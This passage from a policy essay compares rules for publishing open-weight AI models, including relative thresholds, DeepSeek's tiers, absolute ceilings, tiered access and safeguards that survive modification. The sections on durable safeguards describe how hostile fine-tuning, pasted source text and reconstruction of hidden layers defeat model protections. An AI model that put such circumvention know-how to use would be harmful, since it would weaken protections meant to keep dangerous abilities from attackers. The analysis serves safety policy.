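An American company then launches a hosted model at 88. This drops DeepSeek's model to L2, although no new weights have become available to download. The committee still has to compare DeepSeek's model with the red line and should refuse to publish it. A few months later, a Western developer that applies only its own, more lenient absolute threshold publishes the weights of a model at 83.

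DeepSeek's model is now at L1, where it needs neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval. DeepSeek may therefore publish the unchanged model, which it previously had to withhold, unless the applicable safety assessments contain the same red line.

A model could move from L3 to L1 in well under a year. AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If that lag persisted, the best open-weight model would match today's closed frontier in four to seven months, and a model at that level would be in L1 soon afterwards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed the best closed models on AISI's short hacking tasks, so the L3 conditions would probably not have applied to it in that area.

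DeepSeek may find it hard to tell where the closed frontier is. Ding and Anderson point out in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic offers its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations for defensive work. For such a model, DeepSeek might have to rely on the developer's published scores. It can test other hosted models itself, but their refusals and filters would lower their scores. That would make the closed frontier look weaker than it is and put DeepSeek's own model into L3 too early, which is an error on the side of caution.

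One can reasonably argue for taking closed models into account, because their lead gives defenders time to adapt, which Helen Toner calls an "adaptation buffer." But a tier records only which models exist, and defenders may not have used that time.

Western restraint can affect DeepSeek too. Liu reports that Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time for safeguards. Suppose the closed frontier stays at 80 during such a delay while DeepSeek's best model improves from 78 to 81. DeepSeek's model then moves from L2 to L3, and the company has to show a safety margin it would not have needed if its American rivals had stayed ahead.

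### When each side refers to the other

DeepSeek's L1 is slightly stricter than the relative rule c ≤ C + d with a tolerance of zero, because a model that matches the best open-weight one is at L2. If DeepSeek published only L1 models and Western developers followed that version of the rule, neither side would raise the best available level.

But DeepSeek can exceed that level if its committee approves. In the next example, the red line is again at 75, and two Western developers, A and B, each apply a tolerance of 2 points.

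| Decision | Best open-weight model afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | 66 |
| DeepSeek publishes a model at 70 (L2, approved) | 70 |
| A publishes a model at 72 | 72 |
| DeepSeek's committee refuses a model at 74 (L2) because it is too close to the red line | 72 |
| B publishes a model at 74 | 74 |
| A publishes a model at 76 | 76 |
| DeepSeek publishes the model at 74 that it had refused (now L1) | 76 |

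Everyone followed their own rule, and the committee correctly refused the model at 74. The Western developers then passed DeepSeek's red line in steps of 2 points, and DeepSeek's L1 tier allowed it to follow. After one more Western release, at 78, DeepSeek could publish a model at 77, which is above its own red line. DeepSeek's release at 70 had also let the Western developers go higher. Without it, their three releases would have reached only 72.

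L1 is the weak point because its lighter conditions make sense only while the strongest open-weight model is below the red line. Even then, a new model that is weaker than an existing one can still do harm. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. A new model could be somewhat worse at hacking than that one and still be useful to the same hackers.

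### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory also sorts models into levels, but by a different measure. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the paper behind its approach, defines a yellow line as an early-warning threshold below the red line. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need more rigorous safeguards.

Whether a model crosses the yellow line depends on how close it is to a dangerous level, whatever other developers have published. With a yellow line at 65 and a red line at 75, a model that scores 70 is in the yellow zone regardless of how the best open-weight model scores. Under DeepSeek's policy, the same model would be at L2 or L3 if the best open-weight model scored 60, and at L1 if it scored 90. Someone still has to decide where danger begins, and *Towards AI-45° Law* calls for a scientific consensus on the boundaries.

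The laboratory applies its lines to models from many developers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) put every model it covered in the green or yellow zone. None crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

The updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers seven open-weight and six closed models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In capture-the-flag challenges, the models quickly solved tasks of low to medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They also tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their mistakes.

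Unlike DeepSeek's committee, the laboratory is an outside organisation that applies the same lines to competing companies. But it cannot stop another company's release, and its 2026 list did not include a DeepSeek model. It also finished its evaluations on 31 January 2026, before Chinese companies published GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If a model stayed below the yellow line in 2025, a regulator can infer little from that about one released eighteen months later.

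### Reduced hacking ability

Some Chinese developers have tried to make the weights themselves less useful to attackers. In October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training text and reinforcement learning environments. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures, and Moonshot acknowledges that K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

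Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Despite the word "absolute", this is a relative limit. If the frontier includes closed models, the limit is also loose. For example, if the best open-weight model scored 60 and the best closed model scored 80, Moonshot could publish a model that scored 79. That would immediately raise the limit by 19 points for Western developers that follow the relative rule. DeepSeek would put such a model in L2 and compare it with a red line before deciding whether to publish it.

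The filtering still slows the ratchet. If K3.1 Pro were the best open-weight model at hacking, a Western developer would compare its own model's score on Moonshot's test with 81.0% instead of 90.5%. When a leading Chinese developer leaves an ability out of its weights, Western developers cannot describe that ability as already available.

Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, which it released on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive uses, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and excluded material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 gave attackers more help or made harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. The company plans to publish the weights later, with a report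 on its safety tests. Defensive training probably still leaves some offensive ability, because attackers also begin by finding a flaw.

Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without weights. Withholding them protects the full model from modification, but it also brings customers to Alibaba's own service, so safety may not be the only reason. The company has not given up open weights. In December it published those of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to TechNode.

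Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, though it cannot eliminate the risk. An attacker with the weights can try to teach a model what its developer left out. This is harder than removing refusals, and for a model as large as K3.1 Pro it also takes expensive hardware.

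These companies may be anticipating regulation. In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks, and Moonshot announced its limits about a week later. The draft would also let the government restrict the overseas deployment of language models it considers "world-leading". If that restriction covered weights on international download sites, it might stop Chinese releases from raising the baseline. But a model stops being world-leading once somebody releases a better one, so a Western release could free a Chinese model from this restriction as well.

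### Whether foreign developers apply no rule

The argument that a relative threshold keeps rising depends on some developers not applying it to their own releases. In early 2025 Chinese companies were the obvious candidates, but DeepSeek and sixteen others had already signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024 (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). They promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models could do and to set up internal structures for safety.

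Leading Chinese AI companies have published little evidence of safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine of them and found published safety results for 3.6%, or about 31, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. A company can test a model without publishing the results, but then other developers cannot tell what it considers too dangerous to release.

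DeepSeek's policy goes further than the 2024 commitments by naming conditions under which it would not publish weights, so the claim that foreign developers apply no rule is no longer accurate. This doesn't refute the argument, which requires only one capable developer that can exceed the best open-weight model and has no fixed limit of its own. DeepSeek may still exceed that model at L2 and L3. A well-defined red line, if DeepSeek keeps to it, limits how far its own releases can raise the baseline, but Moonshot's stated aim contains no such limit. Tencent's and Alibaba's decisions about particular models do not oblige them to treat later ones the same way.

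The policy weakens a Western developer's excuse that it can publish a dangerous model because DeepSeek will soon publish an equally dangerous one anyway. The developer would have to explain why DeepSeek's committee would approve such a model, or why another company would publish one.

All this depends on a policy that is only days old, and Exame notes that DeepSeek has not named any model whose weights it will withhold. The policy will face a serious test when DeepSeek builds a model at L3 for hacking or biology and cannot show a safety margin. DeepSeek could then offer the model only through its own service, remove the dangerous ability, or wait a few months until other developers' releases had moved the model into a lower tier.

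## Rules that could hold a fixed level of risk

Under both the relative rule and DeepSeek's tiers, a developer may be free to publish a model that it had to withhold a few months earlier, only because someone else has since published a stronger one. Under a rule that holds risk at a fixed level, the other release would not change whether the developer may publish. Several proposals would meet this condition, but their supporters often confuse limiting the danger that Western developers add with limiting the total danger in the world.

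### Western contribution and total risk

Let F be the open-weight models that foreign developers have published, and W those that Western developers have published. The total risk is R(F ∪ W), and the Western contribution is the difference that the Western models make:

**Western contribution = R(F ∪ W) − R(F)**

Western governments and companies decide what goes into W. If they published nothing, the total risk would still be R(F), so no Western release rule could bring it lower.

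Suppose a society could tolerate 100 units of expected harm a year. Foreign models account for 90 and Western models add 8, for a total of 98. A year later, foreign models account for 120. If Western developers cut their contribution to 3, the total is 123, and if they withdraw from open weights entirely, it is still 120. The total can fall back under 100 only if foreign developers hold back before they publish, or if defences improve so that the same models do less harm.

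The formula doesn't account for foreign developers building on Western releases. If they do, part of the harm in R(F) also results from Western decisions, and Western restraint slows the growth of R(F). Even so, a Western company can promise only that its rule will limit its own part of the total risk, not that it will keep the total acceptable.

After a meeting on risk tiers, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) noted that most research looks at individual companies' processes, although society accepts the risk from all companies together. A rule can therefore work as intended at every company that adopts it and still leave the total risk too high.

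Three questions help compare the candidate rules. Does the rule stop the permitted level of risk from rising when others publish? What are the downsides of following it once a foreign model already exceeds the limit? Can outsiders verify that the company complies?

The table shows the answer to the first question for invented numbers. A score of 70 again marks unacceptable risk. The best open model scores 60, and then a Chinese company publishes one that scores 74.

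| Rule for Western developers | Highest score they may publish before the Chinese release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Relative rule with a tolerance of 2 | 62 | 76 |
| The same rule with an absolute ceiling of 69 | 62 | 69 |
| Baseline frozen at 50, with a tolerance of 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Tiered release, with open downloads up to 65 | 65 | 65 |

### An absolute ceiling with a marginal test

Under the combined rule, a model has to stay below a fixed level of danger and also add little to what people can already download. OpenAI ran both tests on gpt-oss. The limit can still rise as others publish models, from 62 to 69 in the table, but it can't go above the fixed level.

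Safety engineers already work in a similar way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a principle called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". It sorts risks into three bands: those that nothing can justify, those that a company must reduce as far as is practicable, and those low enough to accept. A comparison with rivals' models can reasonably influence decisions about risks in the middle band, but it can't justify a risk in the top band.

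Choosing the ceiling is hard. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with government guidance from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends absolute numerical thresholds. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, the maximum tolerances in the literature it surveys run from one event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. That millionfold range would let a company that picks its own figure find a respectable source for almost any ceiling it expected to meet. *Responsible Scaling* recommends that a government agency or an industry body develop the figures instead. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers have to meet it.

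In practice the ceiling would be a capability level with a safety margin, because estimates of expected harm are too uncertain to base a release decision on. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to allow for improvements to a model after its assessment, tests that missed some of its capabilities, and users who get around its protections. For a hosted model, the allowance for improvements covers the time until the next assessment. Once weights are published, a later assessment can't change anything, so the margin has to cover every improvement in method for as long as people keep copies. If better methods might add 6 points to a model's score over the years, a danger line of 70 requires a ceiling below 64.

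Once the Chinese model at 74 is available, the rule still keeps a Western model at 72 closed, even if attackers would gain nothing from its release. This is the main drawback of any fixed limit and the basis of the strongest objection to ceilings.

Outsiders could not verify compliance with today's policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether they define their risk tolerances in terms that others can check, and every company scored below 25%. If a company published a precise limit on risk, open weights would make violations unusually easy to detect, because anyone could download the model, fine-tune it and repeat the test. But this would happen too late to prevent the violation, so a regulator who wanted to prevent one would need access before release.

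### A baseline frozen at a date

A developer could instead measure every model against the technology of a fixed year, such as 2023. With a fixed tolerance, this amounts to an absolute ceiling (a baseline of 50 plus a tolerance of 10 is always 60). Its advantage is that researchers can measure it directly, by comparing volunteers who have the new model with volunteers who don't.

That experiment gets harder to run every year. By 2030, researchers may struggle to find volunteers who have never learned anything from an AI system, or a search engine that works as it did in 2023. They could run the control group once and reuse its result, but later volunteers may differ from the original ones in ways unrelated to the model.

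The frozen comparison can also become misleading as other conditions change. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 10% with the laboratory equipment of 2023. If equipment becomes cheaper and easier to use, the same model might raise it from 10% to 25%. A company that kept to the original conditions would still report an increase of 5 points, when the model now adds 15. A sensible version of the rule would therefore update everything in the baseline except the AI models. The limit would then respond to cheaper equipment or better policing but not to a Chinese release.

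A fixed baseline has the same drawback as a ceiling once a foreign model passes the line. It is somewhat easier to verify than a moving baseline, provided that each developer states the date, the tools and the tolerance, because two companies that test a year apart still compare against the same baseline.

### A shared limit on cumulative increases

Ceilings and frozen baselines apply to one model at a time. If ten companies each publish a model at 69, all ten comply with a ceiling of 69, although ten models may reach more attackers and run on more kinds of hardware than one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the previous edition's warning about this kind of build-up. A rule could address it directly by limiting the total risk from all published models.

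If Western governments agreed that open-weight releases may together add no more than 12 units of expected harm a year, they would have to decide which companies could use those units. If the units were first come, first served, every company would have a reason to publish early and test less. If twelve companies got one unit each, none could release a very useful model that adds 2 units, and companies with nothing to publish would waste their share. If governments sold the units, the richest companies would buy them. Governments could instead give the units to the most beneficial models, but that requires comparing benefits with risks, and AIGI concluded that benefits are still too difficult to estimate for that.

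It is also unclear how many units a release has used. In the earlier example of three developers, each 80% likely to cause a disaster, counting them in order of arrival gave shares of 80, 16 and 3.2 percentage points. A fairer method, which economists call the Shapley value, averages each developer's share over every possible order. Each developer then gets about 33.1 points, a third of the 99.2 total.

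But if a fourth developer of the same kind arrives, the total rises only to 99.8 and each share falls to 25. Each of the first three developers then counts for about a quarter less against the limit, although their models are as dangerous as before. This is the moving baseline problem again, because other developers' releases make one's own look safer. A regulator could avoid it by fixing each developer's share on the day of release. The first three shares would then be 80, 48 and 33.1 points, which add up to more than the real risk and so err on the side of caution.

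If foreign releases count toward the 12 units, one Chinese model could use up the whole allowance and stop every Western release for the year. If they don't count, the rule limits the Western contribution but not the total.

A cumulative limit is the hardest of these rules to verify because it depends on estimates of expected harm for every model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also lists adding different kinds of harm together as an unsolved problem. There is no agreed way to add stolen money to deaths, or either to violations of rights. A cumulative limit is probably more useful as a figure for governments to track than as a rule for individual releases.

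### Tiered release

In *Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a middle way between open and closed models. Developers would grant access in proportion to demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model exceeds defined safety thresholds but has clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download the weights, much as they now apply for health data from the UK Biobank. Others could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights.

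National AI safety institutes would work out the thresholds with experts in fields such as biology, who may not agree. *Beyond the Binary* compares two reports on biological risk, by the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without skilled people, but they looked at different kinds of system and differed greatly in how urgently they described the danger.

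Tiers keep the permitted level of risk from rising only if their boundaries are fixed. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, with an outside audit, for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models. This focuses testing on the most novel models, but the boundary rises whenever a company launches a better closed model. DeepSeek's tiers have the same problem.

The middle tier also leaks. If 500 verified researchers each have a 0.5% chance per year of losing control of their copy, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. With 20 researchers, it is about 10%. After one leak, the model is in effect open to everybody, as happened with Meta's LLaMA 1. Licence terms also do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited this.

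A sandbox avoids the problem because the weights stay where they are. A developer can also publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server, so that nobody can run the model without the server. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as a temporary step before full release. Splitting the model this way slows it down, and in experiments on small models attackers could easily reconstruct a small hidden part.

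When a foreign model already exceeds the threshold, tiers have a smaller downside than a plain ceiling, because vetted defenders and scientists can still use the Western model. But the Centre's researchers acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. Outsiders can easily see which tier a developer has chosen, but someone would have to audit whether it vets applicants properly.

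### Safeguards that survive modification

A Western developer could publish a more capable model if the model stayed below the ceiling even after an attacker modified it. Ordinary safety training does not achieve this. Casper and colleagues report that even methods designed to resist tampering usually fail within several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small update of the weights.

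Removing dangerous material before training works better, at least in biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version ran some of the flagged documents through a small language model to determine which to keep. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

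The filtered models did poorly on questions about biology related to biological threats but matched the others on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (fragments of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by other methods.

This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can last after download, but it has serious limits. A filtered model answered the questions well when someone supplied the relevant scientific abstract. Circuit breaking, a second technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, stopped the model from using the supplied text. But when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with supplied text, they defeated every defence they tested. So an attacker might get the missing biology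 from an unfiltered Chinese model and paste it into a filtered Western one.

Ten thousand steps is also a modest obstacle, since Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Good training data may be harder to get. The harmless research dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, but it is unknown how much the difficulty of getting data would hold back a real attacker. The models in the experiment were also small and weak, and the test used multiple-choice questions.

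Results from larger models are less encouraging. Casper and colleagues count gpt-oss as a case where filtering did not work, and suggest that success may depend on how the filtering is done. Companies rarely publish how much data they removed, which makes comparison difficult. Hacking may be harder to filter than biology because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. Moonshot's filtering lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score by less than 10 points.

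A release rule based on durable safeguards still needs an absolute ceiling, applied to the version of the model that an attacker could make. If that version only has to be no more dangerous than existing models, the limit will move as those models change. When a foreign model is already past the ceiling, this rule has the smallest downside of all the candidates, because honest users still get nearly everything except the dangerous part. Anyone able to fine-tune the published model can also check whether it complies. Few companies report such tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

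*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists 16 problems, including whether anyone can make tampering hard enough to matter. An August version also says that some models might enable acute misuse even with safeguards, and that companies currently have little incentive to develop better ones. A rule that allowed publication only with durable safeguards would give companies that incentive.

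### Limits agreed by the United States and China

Only an agreement that includes foreign developers can limit both R(F) and the Western contribution. The United States and China are talking about AI, but as far as is publicly known, they are not discussing limits on open weights.

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House expected the next meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November the channel was not yet working, and the two governments still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

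Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was more general and referred to preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that the two sides planned a further round of talks for 27 November, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a limit on what developers may publish.

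The most relevant item on the agenda was testing. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reported before the summit that Bessent expected the two countries to exchange practices for evaluating advanced models before release. Shared tests would not themselves limit anything, but the two governments would need them to agree on where a limit lies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

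A narrower agreement might be easier. Each government could agree to stop its own companies from publishing the weights of models above a fixed level of capability in one area, such as help with biological weapons, where neither government gains from giving strangers that ability. Verification would be simpler than in most arms control, because either side could download a published model and run the agreed tests without sending inspectors to the other's laboratories. It would be harder to tell a deliberate release from a theft or a leak. Capable developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France, would also have to accept the limit, and no agreement could undo a release that had already exceeded it.

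### Bans on Chinese models

A government that cannot limit which models Chinese companies publish might prohibit its own citizens from using them. Banks, hospitals and software companies would comply, and American hosting companies would stop offering the models. Someone planning an attack already intends to break more serious laws, and can get a copy from a foreign website, a file-sharing network or another user. Casper and colleagues note that ending official distribution can make a model much less accessible but does not remove existing copies.

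A ban might stop a few novices who would try only one download site. It would hardly affect skilled attackers, and those outside the country would not be subject to it. It would affect defenders more. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the attack on its own servers, and an American company in the same position would need a non-Chinese model under a strict ban.

A ban could also distort the measurement of marginal risk. If a Western developer removed the banned models from its baseline, its own release would appear to add more danger, even though attackers would still have the same alternatives. If the developer kept them in the baseline, the ban would probably increase the pressure to publish Western models, because lawful users could no longer use the Chinese ones.

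### The objection to ceilings

A ceiling looks worst when a Chinese model at 74 is free to download and Western developers have to withhold models at 70 that would give attackers almost nothing new. Start-ups and universities build on the Chinese model instead. Over time, the field's software, specialists and habits develop around developers who may test less and publish less about their tests. The West loses its influence over open models and gains very little safety.

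People who worry about open weights also accept that they have large benefits. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said it was hard to overstate how much open models help safety research and the spread of power, and that both may be necessary for AI to turn out well.

The reply is that a ceiling can apply to only a few dangerous abilities, and few customers choose a model for its knowledge of pathogens. A Western company could publish the best open model in the world for translation, medicine or office work, as long as any version an attacker made from it stayed below the ceiling in biology. The company would lose the open market only where it could not separate the dangerous ability from the useful one. That loss may be small in biology but could be large in programming, where attack and defence overlap, so the objection still largely holds there.

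A fixed ceiling may also add more safety than the objection assumes. A new model is rarely a perfect substitute for an existing one, and a developer that releases weights in the mistaken belief that it is cannot take them back. If the ceiling were lifted as soon as one foreign model passed it, it would amount to the relative rule with a delay. Western developers would then have a reason to prepare models above the ceiling and wait for one careless foreign release.

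Developers can also stay active in the open market without exceeding the ceiling. *Beyond the Binary* suggests helping people adopt existing open models instead of always publishing more powerful ones.

Still, a ceiling that never moved could eventually stop preventing any harm. If defences improved enough, a model at 74 might do less harm than one at 69 does today, and a regulator could then raise the ceiling without accepting more risk. The regulator would have to show that the expected harm from models at the new level had fallen. It could not use the fact that such a model was already available to download as evidence.
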